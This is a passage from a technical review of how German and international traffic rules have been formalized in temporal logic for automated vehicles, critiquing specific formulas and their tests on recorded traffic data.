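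The simulation also suggests that *safe-to-return* itself may be too weak. The slower car needs 11.1 + 7.7 = 18.8 metres to stop, including one second of reaction time, and the ego vehicle needs 17.4 if it keeps its initial speed. A gap of 1.4 metres therefore satisfies the condition, and the ego vehicle reaches it after about 4.5 seconds, almost three seconds before it starts to return. Few drivers would consider it polite to pull in that close. The condition covers an emergency stop from the current speeds, but if the ego vehicle slows down after merging, the driver behind has to brake, which the legal analysis expressly excludes.

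The simulation also starts with a gap of 14.2 metres between the ego vehicle and the car ahead, although the distance condition requires 26.4 metres at the stated reaction time. The program did not report this because none of the three formulas concerns the vehicle in front before overtaking.

### What the theorems cover

A theorem about one of these programs relates two mathematical objects, the program and a definition. The distance program returns "safe" exactly when the model contains no collision, which is the strongest relation possible. For the five rules of 2015, Rizaldi and Althoff describe a general pattern for deriving the checking procedures but report a completed proof only for the brake-light rule. Anyone can rerun the distance proofs, which Rizaldi and Immler (2020), in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, placed in the Archive of Formal Proofs,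 a public collection of Isabelle proofs. The archive still carries them in a proof document dated 6 February 2026 (Rizaldi and Immler, 2026).

Readers still have to trust Isabelle and the generator that turns definitions into Standard ML. The 2016 program computed with exact fractions or with intervals that allow for rounding. For the overtaking example, Rizaldi and colleagues instead replaced real numbers with the computer's ordinary rounded ones. They considered this sufficient for a demonstration, but it means the proofs do not strictly cover the program they ran. The proofs also do not cover the recorded positions and speeds.

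No theorem can show that a definition matches the law, because § 5(4) StVO is not a mathematical object. The "or" in the lane rule, the symmetrical notion of damage and the impossible duty to return are all well-formed definitions, so Isabelle would accept a correct proof about any of them. Finding such mistakes takes both people who know the law and test cases with known answers. Rizaldi and Althoff left consulting legal and transport experts to future work. Two years later the team included lawyers, but its definition of the duty to return was still wrong.

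A proof assistant can help with this search if its user also states what the law obviously implies and tries to prove it from the definition. The lane rule should imply that an ordinary car may leave the rightmost lane to overtake, and the return rule should imply that a driver who starts back at the first safe moment has complied. Neither statement follows from the printed formulas, so the failed proofs would have exposed the errors before anyone ran a simulation.

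## 2019 and 2020: rule sets for German motorways, tried on recorded traffic

By 2017 researchers could check a drive against a distance rule or a single paragraph on overtaking. But a motorway driver must obey many rules at once, and obeying one can mean breaking another, as when a driver brakes hard to restore a safe distance. In 2020 two groups in Munich each published a set of formulas for motorways, where the set stays manageable because there are no intersections, pedestrians or oncoming traffic. Both groups also tested their formulas on recordings of human drivers, which researchers had previously done only for the distance rule.

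### Overtaking on the right as a forbidden sequence

The groundwork came a year earlier. Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll (2019), in *From Specifications to Behavior*, formalized three rules of the Vienna Convention for a planner that compares possible manoeuvres. At each step the planner notes whether the ego vehicle is behind another vehicle (b), to its right (r), to its left (l) or in front of it (f). Overtaking then needs no predicate of its own because it is a sequence of these positions. Article 11 bans overtaking on the right except in congested traffic, and the formula is

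¬congested → G ¬(b ∧ X(b U r U f))

A chain of "untils" groups from the right, so the bracket describes a vehicle that stays behind another, then moves to its right and stays there until it is in front. The trace b, r, r, f contains this sequence and breaks the rule. The trace r, r, f, f doesn't break it, because the ego vehicle was already alongside when the trace began. Esterle and colleagues tried the formula on eight invented traces with known answers, and all eight verdicts were correct.

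The four positions contain no information about speed, so the planner cannot detect congestion from them and needs a signal from another part of the software. The exception for congestion is also outside the "always", so LTL evaluates it only at the first step. If traffic flows freely at the start of a drive and jams ten minutes later, the ban still applies in the jam. This hardly matters for a plan of a few seconds, but it makes the formula unsuitable for checking a long recording.

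### From exceptions to a premise

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, put the exceptions inside the "always" by giving every formula in their set the form G(premise → conclusion). The set is for passenger cars without trailers on dual carriageways. It leaves out breakdowns, indicators, road signs and limited visibility. To get from the StVO to a formula, they follow three steps:

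1. Split the rule into a premise and a conclusion. If it has no premise, start with "always".
2. Find all the exceptions, negate them and add them to the premise.
3. Break the premise and the conclusion down into predicates, or into further rules.

§ 5(1) StVO consists of one short sentence, which requires drivers to overtake on the left. It has no premise, but §§ 7 and 7a contain several exceptions. Traffic on the right may go faster in dense traffic, in lanes that diverge from the main carriageway, in acceleration lanes and, except on motorways, in built-up areas. With these exceptions negated, the premise is

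¬diverging-lane ∧ ¬acceleration-lane ∧ ¬dense ∧ (¬built-up ∨ motorway)

The conclusion negates the sequence from 2019. A lawyer could check the exceptions in this premise against the paragraphs one by one. They would also find that the premise has no separate term for § 7a(3), which lets vehicles in a deceleration lane overtake at moderate speed when traffic on the main carriageway is slow or stationary.

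The StVO does not define dense traffic in numbers, and Esterle and colleagues found no density values that an automated vehicle could use. They defined traffic as dense when there are at least eight other vehicles within 20 metres.

### Definitions borrowed from the courts

Neither the StVO nor the Convention defines overtaking. Rizaldi and colleagues had required a vehicle to leave its lane, pass another vehicle and return. Esterle and colleagues instead followed a 1968 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, under which passing is enough. The difference matters most when a vehicle passes on the right. A driver who stays in the right-hand lane and passes a slower car in the left-hand lane has overtaken it under the court's definition, but not under that of Rizaldi and colleagues. To apply the ruling, Esterle and colleagues changed only the predicates, letting the areas "behind", "right"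 and "in front" overlap so that the same formula also covered passing.

§ 5(2) of the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung*, reproduced by Regierungspräsidium Darmstadt (2022), allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher speed" than that of the vehicle being overtaken. A second ruling, by the Higher Regional Court in Zweibrücken in 2009, put the minimum difference for lorries at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues found no figure for cars, so they used the one for lorries.

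The figure may be too low for cars. § 4(3) requires heavy lorries on motorways to keep 50 metres behind the vehicle ahead. If an 18-metre lorry at 80 km/h overtakes another of the same length at 70 km/h, with a 50-metre gap before and after, it has to gain 136 metres, which takes 49 seconds. A lorry with a speed limit of 80 km/h can seldom overtake much faster than that, but a car usually can, so "substantially" could reasonably require a larger speed difference for a car than for a lorry.

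The formula for this rule has a more serious problem than its threshold:

G((behind ∧ X(behind U left U in-front)) → (speed-adv U in-front))

The premise is true while the ego vehicle is still following the other vehicle, if it later passes on the left. The conclusion then requires the speed advantage from that moment on. A driver who follows a lorry at the same speed, then pulls out, accelerates and passes it 20 km/h faster therefore violates the formula, although § 5(2) hardly forbids this.

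Almost no driver could satisfy the first formula for the duty to return to the right "as soon as possible". Esterle and colleagues chose a weaker reading, under which drivers must not return before they can do so at a safe distance. Their formula requires a safe distance to the vehicle behind at every lane change, and their rule set contains no duty to return.

### The zipper merge

When a lane ends, § 7(4) StVO requires drivers in the continuing lane to let the others in, one after each vehicle, immediately before the road narrows. The rule involves at least three vehicles. Let the ego vehicle drive in the continuing lane directly behind vehicle j, with vehicle k to its right in the lane that is about to end. A zipper situation exists if

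left(ego, k) ∧ ¬in-front(ego, k) ∧ near(ego, k) ∧ lane-end(k)

The ego vehicle is then to the left of k, close to it and not ahead of it, and k is running out of lane. The full premise adds that the ego vehicle follows j, has not yet reached the merging point, and keeps following j at least until j has passed that point. The conclusion is

G((merged(ego) ∧ merged(j)) → ¬follows(ego, j))

Once both the ego vehicle and j have passed the merging point, j must no longer be the vehicle directly ahead. This requires another vehicle, normally k, to have come between them.

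The German text of § 7(4), as reprinted by Forum Verlag, requires drivers to make it possible for others to merge, whereas the formula requires that someone has merged. The ego vehicle therefore violates the formula if it leaves a large gap but k's driver does not merge. Because the "always" in the conclusion applies until the end of the recording, the ego vehicle also violates the formula if k merges correctly but moves to another lane a kilometre later, leaving j directly ahead again. The formula never applies to a left-hand lane that ends, because k has to be on the right.

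### Zipper merge against right of way

§ 18(3) StVO gives traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway the right of way. Under the zipper rule, a driver in the continuing lane has to let others in. Esterle and colleagues concluded that the two provisions contradict each other, because the StVO doesn't make the zipper merge an exception to the right of way. They asked for a clarification in a future version of the code. The court rulings they cite do not clearly favour either driver. A driver in the ending lane may not force the merge if the other driver won't cooperate, and after a collision the courts often divide the blame.

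The provisions are easier to reconcile if read as binding different drivers. § 7(4) requires the driver in the continuing lane to leave a gap. The right of way binds the driver who wants to join, who may use the gap only if it is there. § 7(5) supports this reading, since "in all cases" it permits a lane change only if it cannot endanger others. Both drivers can therefore comply in the same drive, so two formulas written this way would not contradict each other. Austria's Supreme Court took a similar view of Austrian law in a ruling published as JUSLINE's *RS OGH 1979/5/8 2Ob66/79* (1979), holding that zipper merging against an existing priority presupposes the rules on waiving priority.

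If neither driver yields, each can point to a provision that the other has broken. A monitor could report both violations but could not divide the liability between the drivers. It is also unclear whether an acceleration lane counts as a lane that "comes to an end". If it does, every motorway entrance is a zipper merge as well as a right-of-way situation. Esterle and colleagues left the right of way to future work, so their rule set includes only the zipper merge, and the conflict did not arise in monitoring.

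### Merging traffic in Germany and China

They then ran the formulas on the INTERACTION dataset, a collection of recordings of dense traffic. They chose a German road where two lanes merge and part of a three-lane Chinese motorway entrance. For the zipper merge, "near" meant 5 metres. A lane counted as ending 20 metres before its end in China but 55 metres in Germany, because the German lane starts to narrow much earlier. The reaction time for the safe distance was one second.

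| Violation | Germany | China | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipper merge broken | about 1% | over 2% | all vehicles |
| No safe distance to the vehicle behind when changing lanes | about 25% | about 25% | lane changes |
| No safe distance to the vehicle ahead | about 8% | about 4% | recorded time |

The Chinese drivers were not subject to the StVO, so their column shows how often Chinese traffic departs from German rules. The Chinese vehicles also broke the rule on speed advantage much more often than the German ones. Esterle and colleagues suggest that this could be due to differences in the law, in what counts locally as a significant advantage, or in the traffic. The flaw in the formula is another possible cause, since drivers in dense traffic often have to follow a vehicle before they can pass it.

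These results depend heavily on the denominator. A lane change makes a rule's premise true only for an instant, so when Esterle and colleagues divided the violations by the full length of the recordings, the rate was close to zero. When they divided by the time in which the premise was true, it was about a quarter. The zipper figures use all vehicles as the denominator, including those that never met a vehicle in an ending lane, so the rate among drivers who faced the situation must be higher.

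It is unsurprising that a quarter of lane changes at a merge leave no safe gap behind. At 30 km/h, a one-second reaction time requires a gap of 8.3 metres if both vehicles have the same speed and brakes. That gap is enough while two vehicles in the continuing lane follow each other, but they would have to be almost 22 metres apart for a five-metre car to move in between them with safe gaps on both sides. Drivers who merge into a smaller gap and let it grow afterwards violate the formula at the moment of the lane change.

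In *Modeling and Testing Multi-Agent Traffic Rules within Interactive Behavior Planning*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) tested in simulation whether a vehicle can keep both the zipper rule and the safe distance. They took starting positions from the INTERACTION recordings, replaced the other drivers with a computer model and gave the ego vehicle a planner that searches possible sequences of actions. Planners with no penalty for breaking the zipper rule broke it in about 25% of runs. Planners with penalties for both rules never broke it and usually kept a safe distance too, whichever rule had priority. The remaining distance violations came from starting positions that were already unsafe.

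Simulated vehicles that ignored the zipper rule broke it in a quarter of cases, so the 1% rate among German drivers suggests that they do take turns. The comparison is rough, because the simulated ego vehicle had a desired speed of 14 m/s and the vehicles around it had one of 10 m/s, which favoured pushing ahead. The planner and the evaluation also used the same monitor, so the simulation could not reveal a mistake in the formula.

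### From § 4(1) to three seconds

The other group, Maierhofer and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, wrote nine motorway rules in MTL. For each rule, they collected the law, restated it in plain sentences, defined predicates and assembled the formula.

§ 4(1) StVO requires drivers, "as a rule", to keep enough distance to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes. In the restated version, the ego vehicle must keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead in its lane. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too short, the ego vehicle has a fixed time to restore it. The formula is

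G((same-lane ∧ in-front ∧ ¬O[0,3](cut-in ∧ P ¬cut-in)) → safe-distance)

A cut-in begins when the other vehicle occupies more than one lane, overlaps the ego vehicle's lane and points towards it. The duty is suspended for three seconds from that moment. Maierhofer and colleagues calculate the safe distance by comparing stopping positions, as in the earlier derivation. They assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a maximum deceleration of 10 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 10.5 m/s² for the vehicle ahead. Because they assume the vehicle ahead can brake harder, they do not need the separate condition for collisions during braking.

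Suppose both vehicles are driving at 108 km/h and the other one cuts in five metres ahead of the ego vehicle. The required distance is 11.1 metres. If the ego vehicle slows at only 0.45 m/s² for three seconds, the gap grows to 7 metres, and the required distance falls to 6.8 metres because the ego vehicle is now slower. Three seconds are enough without abrupt braking, at least when the speeds are similar. But the time runs from the start of the cut-in, so if the other driver takes four seconds to cross the line, the three seconds end before the manoeuvre does. Maierhofer and colleagues list the three seconds among the parameters that a user can set, since the law does not prescribe them.

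The rule against unnecessary braking permits this recovery by allowing any braking while the gap to the vehicle ahead is shorter than the safe distance. Otherwise, the ego vehicle may brake at most 2 m/s² harder than the vehicle ahead, or at most 2 m/s² if the lane is free. These limits give a numerical meaning to the "safety reasons" that Rizaldi and Althoff had found too abstract in 2015. However, only vehicles count as reasons, so a driver who brakes hard for a deer or a lost exhaust pipe breaks the rule.

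### Passing on the right, defined by speed

Maierhofer and colleagues treat passing on the right as a state. The ego vehicle may not be faster than a vehicle alongside it on the left, unless an exception applies:

G((left-of ∧ faster) → (((queue ∨ slow-moving ∨ congestion) ∧ slightly-faster) ∨ broad-marking ∨ access-ramp))

A driver can break this formula without going through a particular sequence of positions. For example, a driver who draws level on the right and then drops back breaks it, but does not break the formula by Esterle and colleagues, which requires the vehicle to get in front before it counts as a violation.

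The exception for heavy traffic depends on the vehicle in the left lane. That vehicle is in a queue if at least three vehicles ahead of it in its lane are travelling at no more than 60 km/h. For slow-moving traffic the limit is 30 km/h, and for congestion 10 km/h. "Slightly faster" means less than 20 km/h faster. Oddly, the first three vehicles in a queue do not count as part of it, because they never have three slow vehicles ahead of them. A driver on the right may therefore pass the fourth vehicle from the front but breaks the rule when drawing level with the third.

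The two groups worked from the same paragraphs of the code, but their formulas give different results in ordinary traffic. In one example, a line of cars in the left lane is driving at 50 km/h with 20 metres between them, and the ego vehicle is in the right lane at 60 km/h. Under the formula of Maierhofer and colleagues, the ego vehicle may pass all but the first three cars. Under that of Esterle and colleagues, it may pass none of them, because far fewer than eight vehicles are within 20 metres, so the traffic does not count as dense. Both groups put the exception for heavy traffic in the right place, so the disagreement arises entirely in concretization.

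### The emergency lane

§ 11(2) StVO requires drivers to leave a gap for emergency vehicles between the leftmost lane and the lane next to it. For a road at least seven metres wide, the formula by Maierhofer and colleagues amounts to

G((congestion ∨ slow-moving) → (¬shoulder ∧ (leftmost-lane → (far-left ∧ single-lane)) ∧ (¬leftmost-lane → far-right)))

On a narrower road all vehicles must move to the right of the rightmost lane, and they may then use the shoulder.

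According to the German transport ministry (BMV), the duty begins when vehicles slow to walking pace or stop. The formula applies at 30 km/h and below, because "slow-moving" traffic is enough to trigger it, so a driver at 25 km/h in the middle of the lane would break it before the legal duty had begun. Using only the congestion threshold of 10 km/h would come closer to the law. Here too, the count of three vehicles exempts the drivers at the front of each lane, who are closest to the accident, where an ambulance most needs the gap.

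"Far left" means that the vehicle is within 10 centimetres of the left edge of its lane, or within 75 centimetres of a vehicle on its left. The law, however, is about the width of the gap. If two cars, each 1.9 metres wide, drive in adjacent 3.75-metre lanes and stay 40 centimetres from the outer edges, the gap between them is 2.9 metres. A fire engine 2.5 metres wide could get through, but both drivers would have violated the formula.

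### Compliance on German motorways

Maierhofer and colleagues evaluated the rules on more than 2,500 vehicles, mainly from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Each vehicle's recording lasts several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that kept it |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 62.92% |
| No unnecessary braking | 94.93% |
| Speed limits | 77.92% |
| Not impeding traffic flow | 99.79% |
| No stopping | 100% |
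| Not driving faster than traffic on the left | 99.17% |
| No U-turns or reversing | 100% |
| Emergency lane | 100% |
| All of the above | 36.56% |

They left out the ninth rule, on vehicles joining from an access ramp, because the highD recordings contained no ramps. Instead, they checked it on an artificial scenario in which one vehicle broke the rule and two followed it.

Of the vehicles, 63.4% broke at least one rule, but fewer than 2% broke more than one, since the violation rates for the individual rules add up to only 65.3%. If the violations were independent of each other, about 46% of vehicles would have kept every rule, rather than 36.6%. Most drivers who followed too closely therefore did not also drive too fast, probably because a driver close behind another vehicle cannot go much faster than it, whereas speeding requires a free lane.

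### Bad driving, a wrong threshold or a wrong formula

A low compliance rate can mean that people drive badly. This explanation is most plausible for the speed rule, because the law itself gives the limits in km/h. But even this check has no tolerance, so a lorry at 81 km/h counts as breaking its 80 km/h limit, just like one at 100 km/h.

The safe-distance result depends heavily on the assumed reaction time. A later study, *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior on the Basis of Given Traffic Rules* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022), uses an even longer time gap. It applies the American three-second rule to recordings from six US cities by the robotaxi company Waymo. The table shows the distance each assumption would require between two cars travelling at 120 km/h.

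| Study | Assumed time | Required gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rizaldi and colleagues, US Highway 101 | 0 s | 0 m | 99.74% of data points safe |
| Maierhofer and colleagues, highD | 0.3 s | 12.6 m | 62.92% of vehicles always safe |
| Esterle and colleagues, INTERACTION | 1 s | 33.3 m | safe about 92% (Germany) and 96% (China) of the time |
| Bogdoll and colleagues, Waymo | 3 s | 100 m | over 50% of drivers always safe |

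A driver 20 metres behind another car would comply in the first two studies and break the rule in the other two. The results in the last column do not fall steadily as the required gap grows, partly because the studies counted different things. If ten drivers each follow too closely for one second out of ten, the rule is broken 10% of the time but by 100% of the vehicles. Maierhofer and colleagues counted a vehicle as non-compliant if it broke the rule at any step. They assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which suits an automated vehicle. With a realistic human reaction time, fewer of the recorded drivers would have complied.

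The formula itself may also account for some of the 37% of vehicles that did not keep a safe distance. A car straddling a line counts as being in both lanes, so a driver at 120 km/h who pulls out to overtake a lorry at 80 km/h must stay at least 42 metres behind it until the car has completely left the lorry's lane. Drivers who pull out later have a free lane ahead and may see no danger, but the monitor counts them with those who tailgate for the whole recording. Separating the two groups would require the individual cases or the length of each violation, and the published percentages include neither.

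Bogdoll and colleagues measured the degree of each violation instead of counting vehicles. Their score for the distance rule is the share of the required three-second distance that is free, so a driver with 8.5 metres where the rule requires 9 scores 0.94. The average over 14.3 million data points was 0.867, and scores below 0.4 were rare. For speed limits the average was 0.967, and drivers seldom exceeded a limit by more than a quarter. The lowest distance scores became slightly more frequent again, mostly because detection errors made some vehicles overlap in the recordings. A monitor would report these errors as extreme tailgating.

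Recorded traffic can expose a formula that is too strict. Esterle and colleagues treat a violation rate close to 100% as a sign that the formalization is probably wrong, and their first evaluations led them to correct several predicates. But if researchers adjust a predicate until most drivers comply, the same recordings can no longer show that drivers obey the law. An independent check needs other recordings, or a lawyer's judgment on individual cases. Esterle and colleagues left it to future work to look for false alarms and missed violations and to have experts review their legal analysis.

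A formula that is too lenient is much harder to find this way, because it yields high compliance, just as good driving does. The rules on stopping, reversing and the emergency lane all reached 100% on highD, where nobody stopped or reversed and no traffic jam required an emergency lane. Maierhofer and colleagues infer that these rules do not raise false alarms. This is a fair conclusion for stopping and reversing, since the monitor correctly reported no violations for more than 2,500 vehicles moving forwards. The evidence is weaker for the emergency lane, because the rule's premise was never true and its 10-centimetre limit was never tested. A monitor that always reported compliance would also have scored 100% on all three rules. Testing whether the formulas detect violations would require recordings of a car reversing on the motorway or blocking the emergency lane, or invented traces like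 the eight from 2019.

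## 2020 to 2022: intersections, right of way and the British Highway Code

On a motorway, a monitor can usually judge the ego vehicle from the positions and speeds of the vehicles around it. At an intersection, it also needs information about the signs facing other drivers, the state of the lights and the way each vehicle will turn. Two cars approaching from opposite directions can both go straight on without giving way, but if one turns left, it must wait for the other. A second earlier, their positions and speeds may be the same in both cases. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) states that interaction between vehicles creates so many separate cases that models made by hand easily contain errors.

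In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022) extended the Munich motorway rules to German intersections. They point out that in 2019 priority mistakes caused 17.6% of car accidents in Germany, turning, reversing and joining traffic caused another 18.9%, and following too closely caused 16.1%. They wrote five rules in MTL, using the same four-step method as for the motorway and advice from lawyers in Würzburg.

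| Rule | Applies when | The ego vehicle must |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | It crosses the line at a stop sign, and no traffic light is in operation | Have stood at the line for 3 seconds |
| Traffic light | The light for its direction is red, or is yellow and it can still stop | Stay out of the intersection |
| Right before left | A vehicle of equal priority comes from its right, their paths cross, and no light is in operation | Not endanger that vehicle, or not enter |
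| Priority | The other vehicle has higher priority | Not endanger that vehicle, or not enter |
| Left turn | It turns left without priority, and an oncoming vehicle goes straight on or turns right | Not endanger that vehicle, or not enter |

Each of the last three rules concerns the ego vehicle and one other vehicle, so the monitor repeats the check for every other vehicle at the intersection. The predicates for turning left, turning right and going straight depend on the path a vehicle eventually takes, which a planner has to predict. The motorway rule on vehicles about to join from a ramp also requires the planner to predict what a vehicle will do.

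A vehicle can satisfy all five rules by never entering the intersection. If four cars reach an unsigned crossroads at the same moment, all going straight on, each has another car on its right and has to wait. All four comply with the formulas for as long as they stand still. Maierhofer and colleagues acknowledge that in some countries nobody can determine the right of way in this situation.

### Ranking the signs

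To decide who has priority, Maierhofer and colleagues give every approach a number that depends on its sign and on the direction the driver takes. The vehicle with the higher number goes first. The main values are:

| Sign on the approach | Left | Straight on | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority road | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Priority road that bends left | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Priority road that bends right | 4 | 4 | 5 |
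| No sign, or "right before left" | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Give way | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green arrow (right turn on red) | – | – | 0 |

If an approach has several signs, a second number determines which one applies. For example, the small supplementary sign showing a bend in the priority road takes precedence over the priority sign above it.

A driver who turns left normally has to let oncoming vehicles through, but this rule applies only if the turning driver does not have priority. In the table, a driver who follows a priority road around a left-hand bend scores 5 and an oncoming driver at a give-way sign scores 2, so the driver on the priority road may go first.

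The values for "give way" and "stop" are more doubtful. Suppose a side road crosses a priority road, with a give-way sign on one side and a stop sign on the other. A driver at the give-way sign turns left (value 2), and an oncoming driver at the stop sign goes straight on (value 1). Because 2 is higher than 1, the left-turn rule does not apply, and the turning driver may turn in front of the oncoming vehicle. In the wording that Maierhofer and colleagues quote, both signs require drivers to give way, and the only difference is that drivers at the stop sign must stop first. § 9(3) StVO, the basis of the left-turn rule, requires turning drivers to let oncoming vehicles pass and does not distinguish between the two signs.

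The priority rule as printed also has no condition for traffic lights, although the right-before-left rule does. Many German intersections have both lights and priority signs, and the signs apply only when the lights are off. If a driver on the side road enters on green and a driver on the priority road runs a red light and has to brake hard, the monitor reports a violation by the driver who had the green light.

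### "Does not endanger" in seconds and metres

The last three rules share a predicate for not endangering another vehicle. Its legal basis includes § 1(2) of the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), which requires all road users to behave so as not to harm or endanger anyone else. Maierhofer and colleagues also cite § 8(2), a commentary and a ruling by the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig.

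They start from the conflict area, the part of the intersection where two vehicles' paths overlap. Let conflict(a, b) be true when vehicle a is on the path of vehicle b, having come from a different approach. The ego vehicle does not endanger another vehicle o if

(conflict(ego, o) → (¬causes-braking(ego, o) ∧ ¬F[0,1.0] conflict(o, ego))) ∧ (conflict(o, ego) → ¬F[0,0.5] conflict(ego, o))

The first half covers an ego vehicle that crosses ahead of the other vehicle. It must not make the other vehicle brake, and it must leave the area more than 1.0 second before the other vehicle arrives. The second half covers an ego vehicle that crosses behind, which must enter the area more than 0.5 seconds after the other vehicle leaves. The shorter gap makes sense because the other vehicle is already moving away.

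The ego vehicle "causes braking" if the other vehicle is at most 15 metres behind it, measured along the other vehicle's path, and decelerates by at least 1 m/s². Meeting both conditions does not establish that the ego vehicle caused the braking. For example, the ego vehicle still counts as the cause if the other driver slows down to turn right.

The 15-metre limit creates a more serious problem. Suppose the ego vehicle needs three seconds to cross a priority road, and it pulls out when a car on that road is 50 metres away, travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). If the other driver kept that speed, the car would be 8.3 metres away when the ego vehicle cleared the area and would arrive 0.6 seconds later, which is a violation. If the driver instead brakes at 3 m/s², as a sensible driver would, the car slows to 18 km/h in those three seconds and is still 21.8 metres away. It never comes within 15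 metres while braking, and it arrives much more than a second after the ego vehicle has cleared the area, so the monitor reports that the ego vehicle endangered nobody. The ego vehicle passes the check only because the driver with the right of way braked hard. § 8(2) StVO forbids drivers who must give way from endangering or substantially obstructing the others, but the predicate covers obstruction only within 15 metres.

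### Once at a stop line

With shortened names, the formula for the stop sign is

G((passing ∧ stop-sign ∧ ¬light) → O G[0,3](near-line ∧ standstill))

*Near-line* is true when the stop line is less than 1 metre ahead, and *passing* is true at the last step before *near-line* turns false. *Standstill* is true at speeds up to 0.1 m/s, to allow for measurement errors. The conclusion requires the vehicle to have stood near the line for three seconds, starting at some earlier step.

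Suppose a driver crosses two stop lines a few car lengths apart, each with a stop sign, for instance on a side road that crosses both carriageways of a wide avenue. The time steps are one second apart.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near-line | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| standstill | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
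| passing | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |

The driver passes the first line after step 4. The vehicle stood near it from step 1 to step 4, so the conclusion holds. The driver then rolls over the second line after step 7 without stopping. The conclusion holds again because "once" also covers step 1, when the vehicle began its stop at the *first* line. The monitor therefore reports no violation, and after that one proper stop it would also miss every later stop sign the driver ignored in the recording.

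Maierhofer and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a recording contains only one intersection. They argue that this does not limit the rules in a real vehicle, which can frequently update the scene it evaluates. But the verdict then depends on where the software cuts the recording. If it cuts too late, the earlier stop still counts. If it cuts while the driver is waiting at the line, part of the stop is missing and the monitor reports a false violation.

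"Since" (S) solves the problem within the formula:

G((passing ∧ stop-sign ∧ ¬light) → (near-line S G[0,3](near-line ∧ standstill)))

The vehicle must now have stayed near the line from its stop until it passes. This is true at step 4 but false at step 7, because the vehicle was not near any line at steps 5 and 6. One could also name each stop line and require a stop at the named line, but the monitor would then have to check a separate copy of the formula for each line.

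The 1-metre zone can also let fast drivers escape the rule. In a recording with ten steps per second, a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres between steps. If distance is measured from the front bumper, the car can be 1.2 metres before the line at one step and beyond it at the next, so *near-line* is never true. *Passing* is then never true either, and the rule never applies. This would happen to more than a quarter of the drivers who run the sign at that speed, but not to less dangerous drivers who move less than 1 metre per step. A recording with more steps per second reduces the problem, and a *passing* predicate that only compares the two sides of the line would remove it.

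### Where the three seconds come from

No legal source in the paper requires a three-second stop. Maierhofer and colleagues list the duration as a parameter that users can choose, and the text they quote for the stop sign requires drivers only to stop and give way. The trade magazine Autoflotte (2021) describes the duty as unconditional. Drivers must stop where they can see along the other road, and in any case at the stop line, but no length of time is given. A closer translation would require a single time step at standstill, and the separate priority rules would determine how long the vehicle has to wait.

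The formula also requires the driver to stop in a smaller area than Autoflotte's description does. A driver who stops for five seconds 1.5 metres behind the line, then drives on, violates the formula because the stop was outside the 1-metre zone. At a stop sign without a painted line, *near-line* is never true unless someone has added a line to the map, so a driver who does not stop at all satisfies the formula.

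### A yellow light that nobody can run

Under German law as Maierhofer and colleagues restate it, a driver may not cross on yellow if the vehicle can stop before the intersection without braking harder than a set limit, for which they chose 4 m/s². For a vehicle that goes straight on, their formula is

G((straight ∧ (red ∨ (yellow ∧ (can-stop S ¬yellow)))) → (¬in-intersection ∧ ¬passing))

The part with "since" is meant to select drivers who had enough room to stop when the light changed. It requires *can-stop* to have been true at every step since the light was last not yellow, including the current step. Suppose a car is travelling at a constant 50 km/h, at which it needs 24 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s², and the light turns yellow when the car is 40 metres from the intersection.

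| Step (1 s apart) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| light | green | yellow | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| metres to the intersection | 54 | 40 | 26 | 12 | entered |
| can-stop | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| premise true | no | yes | yes | no | no |

The driver had ample room and should have stopped. At steps 1 and 2 the premise is true, and so is the conclusion, because the car has not reached the intersection yet. From step 3 the car can no longer stop in time, so the premise is false and the rule no longer applies when the car enters the intersection. Drivers can therefore avoid violating the rule by not braking until it is too late to stop. Only a driver who could still stop while crossing the line can violate the yellow part of the formula. If the line is 1 metre from the intersection, that driver can be going at most 10 km/h.

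The formula has to remember whether stopping was possible at the moment the light changed. One could replace *can-stop* S ¬*yellow* with

yellow S (yellow ∧ P ¬yellow ∧ can-stop)

This means that the light has been yellow since a step at which it had just changed and the vehicle could still stop. In the example this is true from step 1, so the monitor reports a violation at step 4. The repaired formula still does not allow for the driver's reaction time. With one second to react, the car would need 38 metres to stop, slightly less than the 40 metres available.

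### Recorded, simulated and invented intersections

Maierhofer and colleagues checked the rules on more than 2,000 recorded and simulated vehicles. The recordings come from two of the German intersections filmed by drone for the inD dataset.

| Data | Rule | Result | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| inD, two intersections with signs | Priority, left turn | Almost all vehicles complied | – |
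| inD | Stop sign | About 90% complied | Drivers rolled past slowly, or stopped on or just after the line |
| Simulated traffic lights | Left turn | Almost all vehicles complied | – |
| Simulated traffic lights | Traffic light | About 18% broke the rule | Most of these vehicles stopped slightly too late |

The 90% figure overstates how well drivers obeyed the stop-sign rule, because most of the recorded vehicles never passed a stop sign. The 10% that broke the rule were therefore more than a fifth of those that did pass one. Some of these drivers may have stopped fully but for only two seconds, which the formula treats as not stopping.

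The 18% figure is weak evidence about human driving because a traffic simulator, SUMO, controlled the vehicles and gave them random behaviour. A simulated car that stops with its bumper 10 centimetres past the line breaks the rule, just like one that drives through at full speed. The figure mainly reflects a small difference between where SUMO stops cars and where the formula requires them to stop.

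The researchers also built test scenes by hand for all five rules, which the motorway study had done for only one. In one scene a driver fails to give way on a road with priority signs, and in another a driver runs a red light. The monitor identified the offending vehicle both times. A similar scene with a driver running a yellow light at normal speed would have exposed the mistake in that formula.

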